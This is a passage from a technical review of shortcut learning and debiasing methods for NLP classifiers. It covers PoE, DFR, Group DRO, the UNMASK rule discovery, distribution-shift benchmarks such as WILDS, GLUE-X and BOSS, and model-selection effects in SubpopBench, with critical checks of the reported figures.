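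They built six tasks, each with two labels. Three used pairs of number sequences, and the classifier had to decide, for example, whether the first number in one sequence was larger than the first in the other. The other three used pairs of sentences and required knowledge of synonyms, logical reasoning with "and" and "or", or common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

The targeted shortcut was a token associated with one label. In the synonym task, for instance, "like" replaced "hate" in some entailment pairs and "love" replaced it in some non-entailment pairs. The hidden shortcut was an overlap between the two texts. In pairs with this shortcut, each text began with "What we think" or "What we believe". The two texts had the same opening in entailment pairs and different openings in non-entailment pairs.

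Ravichander and colleagues tested reweighting, PoE and confidence regularization with BERT. Confidence regularization trains the main model to match the predictions of an ordinarily trained model, made less confident where the shortcut predicts the label. It raises each of those predicted probabilities to the power $1 - p$ and rescales them to sum to 1, where $p$ is the probability the bias model gives the correct label. With two classes and $p = 0.95$, a prediction of 99% becomes a target of 56%.

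The table shows how often predictions matched the label associated with each shortcut, averaged over five runs. A classifier that ignores the shortcut scores about 50%. "CR" stands for confidence regularization.

| Task | Targeted shortcut: ordinary | Targeted: PoE | Hidden shortcut: ordinary | Hidden: reweighting | Hidden: PoE | Hidden: CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 98.6% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
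| Larger sum of five numbers | 97.8% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9% | 50.2% | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms | 90.2% | 49.5% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Logic | 84.7% | 49.5% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Common sense | 92.4% | 47.7% | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

PoE and reweighting almost completely removed the targeted shortcut, so both would have appeared successful on a challenge set for that shortcut alone. But both increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in only three, so the paper's statement that debiasing consistently has this effect is too broad.

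The switch results from the loss function. PoE reduces the influence of examples that the targeted shortcut already explains, but any other feature that predicts the label remains useful. A sentiment classifier that no longer benefits from using a studio's name could still learn to rely on "Spielberg".

Accuracy on examples without either shortcut shows whether the classifiers learned the tasks. PoE produced the largest gain over ordinary training, raising accuracy on synonyms from 67.6% to 70.1%. The other gains were at most one point. On divisibility and common sense, every method stayed close to 50%.

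Ravichander and colleagues then left out the hidden shortcut, so the classifier had no second one to switch to. This helped on the simplest number task, where PoE raised accuracy without shortcuts from 86.7% to 95.2%. On divisibility and common sense, accuracy stayed near 50%. Debiasing can help only when the classifier is able to learn the task.

They repeated the experiments with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger encoder, and reached the same conclusions. But the data are artificial and contain at most two shortcuts. Real datasets may contain many weaker ones, so the near-total switch to a hidden shortcut may be an extreme case.

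### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for shortcuts without a human list. The editing test described earlier is one part of a longer procedure, which also produces groups for debiasing:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text.
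2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals for MultiNLI remain.
3. Statistical tests find the rules that predict a label, and the rules must pass again on examples held out from the first test. The ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision go forward.
4. GPT-4o writes the edits for each rule. Code confirms that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the intended answer, to check that the correct label is unchanged.
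5. A rule counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the change is statistically significant.
6. Each of these rules is combined with the labels to define groups, which are cut to equal size.

One rule is true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Removing this overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by an average of 15 points. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label.

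Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules with several debiasing methods. In PoE, the bias model's only input is which rules apply to a text. A variant adds inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to examples with a rare combination of rule and label. For DFR, they retrained either the last layer, as is usual, or the whole network on the balanced groups. "Embedding penalty" is the method from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which for MultiNLI used a standard negation indicator instead of the new rules. The table gives means over three runs.

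| Method | HANS: BERT | HANS: RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group: BERT | CivilComments worst group: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.41% | 74.48% | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| PoE | 63.84% | 78.01% | 65.96% | 64.88% |
| PoE with inverse-probability weighting | 64.99% | 78.56% | 64.66% | 61.81% |
| Embedding penalty | 59.59% | 75.29% | 67.06% | 67.57% |
| DFR, last layer | No gain | No gain | 71.84% | 72.12% |
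| DFR, whole network | 56.84% | 76.73% | 67.03% | 71.78% |

With BERT, weighted PoE raised the HANS score by 12.58 points, more than four times the standard error across runs. Its 1.15-point lead over plain PoE is well within that error. On CivilComments, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.87 points, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

Despite the gain in total HANS accuracy, BERT still did worse than guessing on non-entailment pairs. Weighted PoE raised its average accuracy on them from 5.4% to 36.5%, while guessing would give 50%. These figures and the total imply that accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 99.4% to about 93.5%. The paper says it stayed above 97% for every method except one that erases features from the network's vectors, but that claim is inconsistent with the paper's own totals.

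On CivilComments, seven of the ten rules concern identities or social issues such as racism. Another detects insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this rule does not describe a shortcut.

The identity rules may also contribute less than the result suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced UNMASK's rules with ten insult words found by a simple word count, none of which named any of the eight identities. DFR still reached 64.80% worst-group accuracy, though with a standard deviation of 6.91 points. Candidates from the same word count that passed UNMASK's statistical tests gave 68.19%. This fits the earlier finding that correcting for the small number of toxic comments accounts for much of the gain on this dataset.

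### Why the ranking of methods reverses

The best method on HANS was among the weakest on CivilComments, while DFR did best on CivilComments but failed on inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that these reversals depend on where the shortcuts are. In MultiNLI, the shortcuts are patterns of words and syntax spread over three labels, and changing only the last layer may not be enough to correct them. In CivilComments, they are mostly identity mentions associated with one label, and the frozen encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well. Ravuru and Srivastava also suggest that a simple bias model suits the shortcuts in inference better than those in toxicity.

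Comparing the two versions of DFR partly tests this explanation, since both use the same groups. On MultiNLI's worst group, which has 87 test examples, BERT scored 37.9% when only the last layer was retrained and 68.6% when the whole network was. On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer was better. Both results fit the explanation, but RoBERTa's accuracy on the same MultiNLI group was 70.9% with last-layer DFR, almost the same as with ordinary training, so the failure also depends on the encoder.

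Reducing BERT's reliance on the rules did not ensure that it learned the task, as Ravichander and colleagues also found in their experiments. Last-layer DFR reduced the effect of removing the rules by 62%, slightly more than PoE's 52%, but did much worse on inference.

The encoders' ranking also reversed between benchmarks. With ordinary training, RoBERTa beat BERT by 22 points on HANS but was 3.3 points worse on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's stronger pretraining helps it with word order but also makes it learn stronger associations between identities and toxicity. Their edits don't support the claim about associations. Removing identity-related patterns from comments changed the two encoders' predictions by nearly the same amount, and usually slightly less for RoBERTa. But each edit removed all detected patterns from a comment at once, so this test is also inconclusive.

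### Testing a method on the shortcut it was told about

A method that receives a description of a shortcut has an advantage on a test of that shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava treat worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI as secondary because its groups depend on negation, which their rules also target. They say HANS avoids this problem, but three of the nine rules they confirmed for BERT measure word overlap, the shortcut HANS was built to test. Their instructions to GPT-4o also mention word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule may check, so GPT-4o did not rediscover these shortcuts fully independently.

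Recent work with larger language models has the same weakness. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) used HANS and other datasets to build 15,388 training examples that contrast sound reasoning with shortcut reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model then scored 99.6% on HANS, compared with 51.2% for a standard preference-training method. On WinoBias, a gender-bias test that was not among the training sources, all the methods scored between 48% and 51%.

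Debiasing can still fail when the shortcut is known. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical cases that included a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of training cases and misleading in every test case. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 37.0% accuracy. Adding an instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses and avoid relying on them lowered accuracy to 20.7%. A training loss that rewarded answers under the right principle and penalized them under the misleading one raised it to 45.2%, still 23 points below the model's accuracy on cases without a suggestion.

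A stricter test withholds some shortcuts or sentence types from the method. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, which raised its HANS score to nearly 100%, and then repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT still improved on some of the withheld templates. On pairs with subject and object swapped, for example, its accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

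On others, the extra training created a new shortcut. BERT had previously been right on all passive sentences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". When McCoy and colleagues left these out of the extra training but included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, accuracy on the withheld pairs fell to 0%. BERT had apparently learned to reject any hypothesis after a passive premise. Testing only on templates seen in training would have missed this failure.

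One of the UNMASK comparisons is another test of this kind, although it was not designed as one. Ravuru and Srivastava ran PoE with rules that each detected a single word and so could not express overlap between premise and hypothesis. BERT still reached 60.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training and 63.8% with the UNMASK rules. Much of PoE's gain may therefore not depend on rules that capture word overlap. But the single-word result comes from one random seed, and on non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap, the three UNMASK runs ranged from 37.4% to 74.7%, which includes the single-word run's 40.1%.

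Testing on several sets can show whether a gain extends beyond the targeted shortcut. Plain PoE raised BERT's HANS score by 11.4 points but barely changed its SNLI accuracy, which was 80.2% compared with 80.1% from ordinary training. On the three rounds of ANLI, the PoE-trained model scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%, all below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

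## Text from new sources and models with unknown training data

Tests on text from new writers, websites or datasets measure a classifier's accuracy under a realistic change in its input. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show which feature caused it, and accuracy on the new text can be lower than worst-group accuracy on the original data.

### New reviewers

In Amazon-WILDS, a product-review dataset from Koh and colleagues, a classifier predicts a review's star rating from its text. The training set contains 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set contains 46,950 reviews by other people, 75 from each. Koh and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile, which the classifier reaches or exceeds for about 90% of reviewers. Unlike accuracy for the worst reviewer, this measure doesn't depend on one unusual person.

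With ordinary training, DistilBERT classifies 71.9% of the reviews correctly, but its accuracy on individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8%. Chance explains little of this spread. If the true accuracy were the same for every reviewer, samples of 75 reviews each would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Removing this sampling error, and assuming a roughly normal distribution, gives a true 10th percentile of about 55%.

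The table compares ordinary training with four other methods. CORAL penalizes differences between domains (here, reviewers) in the means and covariances of the network's features. "Known reviewers" are people whose other reviews were in the training data.

| Method | New reviewers: 10th percentile | New reviewers: average | Known reviewers: 10th percentile | Known reviewers: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
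| Ordinary training | 53.8% | 71.9% | 57.3% | 74.7% |
| CORAL | 52.9% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% |
| IRM | 52.4% | 70.5% | 54.7% | 72.9% |
| Group DRO | 53.3% | 70.0% | 55.8% | 72.5% |
| Label reweighting | 52.0% | 68.6% | 54.4% | 70.7% |

No method beats ordinary training. At the 10th percentile the differences are tiny, since one review out of 75 is worth 1.3 points and all the scores are consistent with 39 to 41 correct answers per run. The averages are more precise, and the other methods' averages are 0.8 to 3.3 points below that of ordinary training.

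The accuracy gap between reviewers is almost as wide among those seen in training, so most of it is not caused by reviewers being new. Being new lowers 10th-percentile accuracy by only 3.5 points. Some people may write reviews that give few clues to their rating. To separate difficulty from distribution shift, Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test set fixed and comparing the classifier with one trained on data like the test data. They had too few reviews per person to do this for the reviewers whose ratings the classifier predicted worst.

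WILDS also tested splits of Amazon reviews by product category and year, and of Yelp reviews by user and year. The benchmark excludes many of these shifts because they caused only modest drops in performance. We therefore can't use WILDS to estimate how often a new source causes a serious failure.

Of the ten WILDS datasets, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO clearly improved accuracy only on CivilComments, where the test groups also occur in training. CORAL and IRM raised worst-group accuracy there by about 10 points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to sampling the rare groups more often, not to the methods' penalties.

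### Genres as environments

IRM needs environments in which the shortcut's strength varies. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM helped only a little when the environments were MNLI genres, and helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study by Peyrard and colleagues, where invariant training of language models helped more in controlled bias-removal experiments than on broad, mixed collections of text.

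How much variation IRM needs between environments also depends on the penalty strength. In the earlier example of a planted marker, a gap of about 3 points was enough at $\lambda = 100$. On Amazon-WILDS, $\lambda = 1$ was selected in the search over settings. At that strength, the marker would need a gap of 32 points, which is impossible because the reliability of a feature that averages 85% can differ by at most 30 points between environments. A weak penalty can therefore leave IRM close to ordinary training even when the shortcut's strength varies.

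### Whole datasets as test sets

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training data of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark, and added 15 test datasets with matching labels. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on sentences from film reviews was also tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Scores were on average 20% lower than on GLUE.

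People also did worse on the new datasets. After seeing a few examples from the original data, annotators scored 87.1% on the original sets and 80.1% on the new ones. Their relative fall was about 8%, compared with 16% for the best model. The human scores for three tasks were provisional, but the comparison suggests that part of the models' fall comes from harder texts or different labelling standards.

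Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, object that earlier benchmarks relied on popular datasets that were often too similar to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, three of them classification. For each task, they selected the datasets as follows:

1. Choose a large and varied training set. For sentiment, this was Amazon reviews from 29 product categories.
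2. Compute an average vector for each candidate dataset and discard candidates too similar to the training set. Keep at most one dataset per type of source.
3. Train a model on the training set and give priority to the datasets on which its accuracy drops most.

In step 3, T5-large, a pretrained network with about 740 million parameters, scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb. It scored only 75.2% on SST (film reviews), 49.9% on SemEval (tweets) and 47.4% on DynaSent, and BOSS uses these last three.

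The choice of test sets largely determines how fragile a model looks. T5-large lost 1.6 points on sentiment in GLUE-X but 33 points on average in BOSS, partly because BOSS adds a neutral label. Neither figure is typical of a new source, since Yuan and colleagues looked for large drops.

The BOSS sentiment results also show why the cause of a failure is hard to identify. The Amazon test reviews average 55 words, while the texts in the three new datasets average 14 to 20. DynaSent includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model, so it is partly a challenge set. The drop could come from length, vocabulary, the definition of "neutral", a shortcut, or a combination of these.

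### Robustness methods on BOSS

Yang and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning on MNLI and found that training the last layer first and then the whole network was slightly better than standard fine-tuning, while training only the last layer was worse. They ran no debiasing methods on GLUE-X.

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods. Only one is a debiasing method in the sense used here: an ensemble that, like PoE, trains the main model together with a bias model. The other four are general robustness methods. EDA makes small random edits to the training texts, FreeLB adds small disturbances to the word vectors, focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently, and label smoothing trains toward less certain labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three new test sets for each task.

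| Method | Sentiment: Amazon | Sentiment: new | Toxicity: Civil Comments | Toxicity: new | Inference: MNLI | Inference: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.9% | 57.5% | 87.2% | 63.4% | 89.4% | 45.5% |
| EDA | 91.7% | 56.7% | | | 65.6% | 42.4% |
| FreeLB | 91.4% | 57.5% | 85.6% | 64.6% | 89.8% | 46.9% |
| Focal loss | 91.0% | 57.7% | 87.1% | 62.6% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| Label smoothing | 90.2% | 56.6% | 86.7% | 62.8% | 89.7% | 46.2% |
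| Ensemble with a bias model | 50.7% | 53.4% | 83.0% | 57.8% | 77.7% | 23.6% |

FreeLB does best overall, but it improves these averages by at most 1.4 points. The ensemble is the worst method on all three tasks, and its accuracy on Amazon also fell by 40 points. PoE lost only 1.5 points on ordinary FEVER data in an earlier experiment, so the collapse is probably due more to this bias model or its training than to the general approach.

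Some of the reported scores also look wrong. EDA's four toxicity scores are identical to those of ordinary training, so the table leaves them out. The ensemble scores 17.79% on two unrelated inference datasets. Yuan and colleagues say they used the smaller T5-base for these comparisons, yet the sentiment scores for ordinary training match those of T5-large. If only the baseline used the larger network, the comparison favors the baseline. BOSS is therefore weak evidence about debiasing, and it includes no results for Group DRO, JTT, DFR or IRM.

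### Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

Across whole benchmarks, models that score higher on the original test sets often score higher on new ones too. For the 19 fine-tuned models in GLUE-X, the correlation between the average scores on the original and new test sets is above 0.95. The relation can differ for individual tasks. Yang and colleagues describe it as inverse for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, although the scores in their GLUE-X tables have a correlation of about +0.6.

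Yuan and colleagues varied the model's size, the number of training steps and examples, and the number of trainable parameters. In sentiment analysis and most toxicity tests, accuracy on the new datasets rose linearly with accuracy on the original one, but more slowly. For most inference datasets, accuracy on new text fell and then rose as accuracy on the original dataset increased, forming a V. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn a shortcut such as word overlap and only later the task itself. But with ANLI as the test set, accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the V is weak evidence for this explanation.

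The AdvCivil dataset consists of Civil Comments texts that an automated procedure altered to mislead a classifier. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on the altered ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models relied more on shortcuts, which the alterations destroy. The same decline need not occur on comments from a new website, since those have not been altered to cause errors.

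A high correlation between pretrained models' accuracy on in-distribution and shifted text is also weak evidence about debiasing. It means that encoders that do better on one kind of text tend to do better on the other. A debiasing method is supposed to change that relation by giving higher accuracy on shifted data than other classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy.

### Generative classifiers

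Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, try to achieve this by reversing the prediction. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label, then chooses the label that makes the text most probable. For text, Li and colleagues train a language model with the label at the start of each example. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, its score for label $y$ is

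$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y).$$

An ordinary classifier can use a shortcut to reduce its loss to nearly zero on most examples, and it then learns little from them. A generative classifier must predict every word, so it keeps learning from the rest of the text. It still uses the shortcut, but as one piece of evidence among many. In the film reviews, the marker changes the log-odds of a positive review by 2.94. If the words were independent given the label, five opinion words that are each three times as common in positive reviews would add $5 \ln 3 = 5.49$, which would outweigh the marker.

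CivilComments is the only text dataset in the experiments, and it tests a change in group proportions, not a new source. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch and chose settings by class-balanced accuracy, without group labels.

| Method on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9% | 49.4% |
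| JTT | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Class balancing | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Same network, trained to predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Same network, trained to predict text and label | 91.7% | 35.4% |

The last two rows show that the gain comes from predicting the text given the label, not from the architecture or from learning to predict text in general. However, average accuracy falls by a large amount. If the same group is worst for both methods, the generative classifier would beat ordinary training only if more than 57% of the comments resembled that group and the rest resembled the original test data.

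On images, generative classifiers also did better under domain shift, but there is no such result for text. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with artificial features, the generative classifier did not use the shortcut when the relevant feature was highly consistent. When they made that feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary classifier both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

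### Prompted language models

Researchers know which labelled examples a fine-tuned encoder was trained on, but they usually don't know what data a prompted large language model was trained on. The texts in a dataset that is new to the researchers may have been in the model's pretraining data, possibly with their labels.

BOSS compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, with the fine-tuned network. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 87.8% on Amazon reviews, below the fine-tuned network's 90.9%. On the three new sentiment datasets, it averaged 72.5%, compared with 57.5% for the fine-tuned network. Its higher average on the new datasets could be due to better generalization or familiarity with the test data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two, and that they could be sure of a shift only if the test text was published after the model's training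 data were collected.

Later work has not solved this problem. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its benchmarks are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BOSS among the out-of-distribution tests for such models.

### Removing words from old and new test items

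In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on inference items from which they had removed all words of one class, such as nouns, or whose words they had shuffled. A model that still answers correctly may recognize an item it has memorized, or it may use a cue that survives, such as a negation. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model retains:

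$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on the clean items. Its $R$ of 72 means that it was still right on about 73% of them without any nouns.

Removing words also pushes language models toward a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Where the models provided answer scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek's $R$ on MNLI from 22 to 49, so uncorrected accuracy would have greatly understated how much it retained.

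They also built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and people checked the labels. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid known cues. The table shows $R$ after the nouns are removed.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
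| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight models retained more accuracy on new items in MNLI style than on new items without cues, and they could not have memorized either kind. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed negations and other function words, all seven models tested retained more accuracy on the items without cues. These results favor shortcuts over memorization as the explanation. The models scored 93% to 98% on clean items without cues, so they could also draw the inferences when the known cues were absent.

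A comparison of older items supports the same conclusion. OLMo's pretraining data are largely public, and a search of an earlier version of the data found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. If memorization made models robust to missing words, we would expect them to be more robust on ANLI than on MNLI, but they are less robust. For the four models with open weights, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 comparisons between items whose premises they had found and the rest. Only seven differences were statistically significant, with some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

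This evidence concerns accuracy after words are removed, so it doesn't show that the original MNLI scores are free of memorization. The search would also miss paraphrased copies. Most new items had only one human annotator, and the two styles differed in length as well as cues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI, but its scores come from 400 items per task.

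The experiments did not include any debiasing methods. To test one on such models, researchers would need newly written items with and without the suspected cue. They would also have to consider what the model had already learned in training. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge, not a shortcut in the wording.

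## Comparisons across many methods and benchmarks

Developers who test their own debiasing method can put more effort into tuning it than its competitors. In a large comparison, one team can give every method the same encoder, data and tuning budget. The team can also check how much a method's rank depends on the available group labels and the choice of benchmark.

### SubpopBench

SubpopBench, which Yang and colleagues built for *Change is Hard*, tests 20 methods on 12 datasets. Three of the datasets contain text (CivilComments, MultiNLI and a set of clinical notes), and the rest contain photographs or chest X-rays. The methods include Group DRO, CVaR DRO, JTT, Learning from Failure, DFR, IRM and several corrections for rare labels.

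For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the best one, and retrained with it under three random seeds. They used BERT for both text datasets. They repeated the comparison in three settings:

- Groups are known in training and model selection. Here they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so the results show roughly the best that each method can do.
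- Groups are known only in the validation data, where worst-group accuracy decides which model to keep.
- Groups are unknown everywhere. The selection rule is then worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label where the classifier does worst.

When the training groups are unknown, a method that needs groups treats each label as a group. Group DRO then focuses training on the label with the highest loss and uses no information about identities or negation.

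The table gives worst-group accuracy. Resampling draws every group equally often, or every label if the groups are unknown. CRT trains the network normally, then retrains the last layer with resampling. SqrtReWeight is a milder form of reweighting that uses the square root of the usual weights.

| Method | CivilComments: groups known | CivilComments: validation only | CivilComments: none | MultiNLI: groups known | MultiNLI: validation only | MultiNLI: none |
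|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 66.8% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| IRM | 63.2% | | | 63.6% | | |
| CVaR DRO | 68.7% | 68.7% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| JTT | 64.3% | 64.3% | 51.0% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.0% | 50.3% | 42.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 57.3% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 66.5% | 64.4% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
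| Resampling | 73.3% | 68.2% | 61.0% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| CRT | 71.1% | 68.5% | 67.8% | 70.7% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| SqrtReWeight | 71.7% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 66.6% | 63.8% |

On MultiNLI, Group DRO gains 9.2 points over ordinary training when it uses group labels for the training data. Without those labels, no method in the full comparison beats ordinary training by more than half a point. On CivilComments, several methods help even without any group labels, and SqrtReWeight helps most.

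Small differences in this table mean little, because chance in the hyperparameter search and the training runs can produce gaps of about 3 points. MultiNLI has almost exactly the same number of training examples for each label, so reweighting or resampling by label is nearly identical to ordinary training. With validation groups, these methods should all score about 69.5%, but resampling scored 67.5% and SqrtReWeight 66.6%. Chance may also explain why ordinary training did worse when selected on the test set (66.8%) than on validation data (69.5%).

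Yang and colleagues relate the results to the kind of imbalance in each dataset. They measure the association between the annotated attribute $A$ and the label $Y$ by normalized mutual information,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one gives about the other and $H$ is the uncertainty about each. The result is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.67 for the bird photographs in Waterbirds but only 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. Negation is a strong sign of contradiction when it occurs, but it occurs in few MultiNLI pairs, so it explains little about the labels overall.

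They also balanced the training of the last layer and the encoder separately. Balancing the last layer gave average gains of 8.1 on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and 11.9 on those dominated by rare labels. It gave no gain where the main problem was a rare attribute, as in MultiNLI, but balancing the encoder gave a small gain of 1.1 there. These averages cover both text and image datasets, but they fit the UNMASK experiments, where last-layer DFR was best on CivilComments and failed on natural language inference.

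The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of method. In a separate test on CivilComments without group labels, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.6% with BERT, 61.0% with RoBERTa and 14.7% with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. DFR raised GPT-2's accuracy to 51.7% but lowered BERT's to 62.4%. Testing DFR on only one of these encoders could therefore show either a large gain or a loss.

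### How model selection changes the ranking

When validation group labels are used to choose the model, JTT beats ordinary training on CivilComments by 1.1 points and Group DRO beats it by 6.3. Without those labels, JTT is 12.2 points worse than ordinary training and Group DRO is 1.7 points worse. The training procedures are the same in both settings.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared choosing models by average validation accuracy with choosing them by worst-group validation accuracy. Across two text and two image datasets, choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter most for model selection. Choosing by average accuracy had also undone P-DRO's debiasing on BiasedSST. On FDCL18, using group labels only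 for validation raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 14.5 points.

Yang and colleagues argue that much of this loss comes from using average accuracy to choose the stopping point, and that other rules that don't need group labels do better. They applied different stopping rules to the models they had already trained and compared each result with the best possible stopping point. The table shows the average loss in worst-group accuracy, in points.

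| Stop at the best validation value of | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| AUROC | 8.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Average accuracy | 13.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Calibration error | 14.4 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

Average accuracy is a poor criterion on CivilComments because most comments are harmless, and a model can score well while missing many of the toxic ones. MultiNLI has balanced labels, so average accuracy and class-balanced accuracy are the same.

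When Yang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters as well as the stopping point by worst-class accuracy, the loss from having no validation groups was still less than 2 points on average over all datasets. The loss was larger on CivilComments, where it averaged 4.8 points over the 17 methods tested both with and without validation groups. Reweighting by label lost 10.6 points and JTT lost 13.3.

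The published accuracies suggest why. About 17.5% of the comments in SubpopBench are toxic. We can calculate from this share and Group DRO's average and class-balanced accuracies that the version chosen with validation groups correctly classifies about 84% of harmless comments and 78% of toxic ones. The version chosen by worst-class accuracy correctly classifies about 81% of each. It reaches this balance by labeling more comments toxic, which probably hurts accuracy most on harmless comments about often-attacked identities. Worst-class accuracy can't show this because it averages over all harmless comments.

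### Why published scores for the same method differ

Published worst-group accuracies on CivilComments range from 61.5% to 72.5% for Group DRO and from 51.0% to over 69% for JTT. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) report the highest Group DRO figure in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, where they reran the SubpopBench methods with groups known throughout. Idrissi and colleagues used a larger tuning budget of 50 hyperparameter combinations, each run five times.

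| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Results from | Groups in training | Groups in model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 61.5% | Yang and colleagues | No | No |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | Yang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on the test set |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | Idrissi and colleagues | Yes, four broad groups | Yes |
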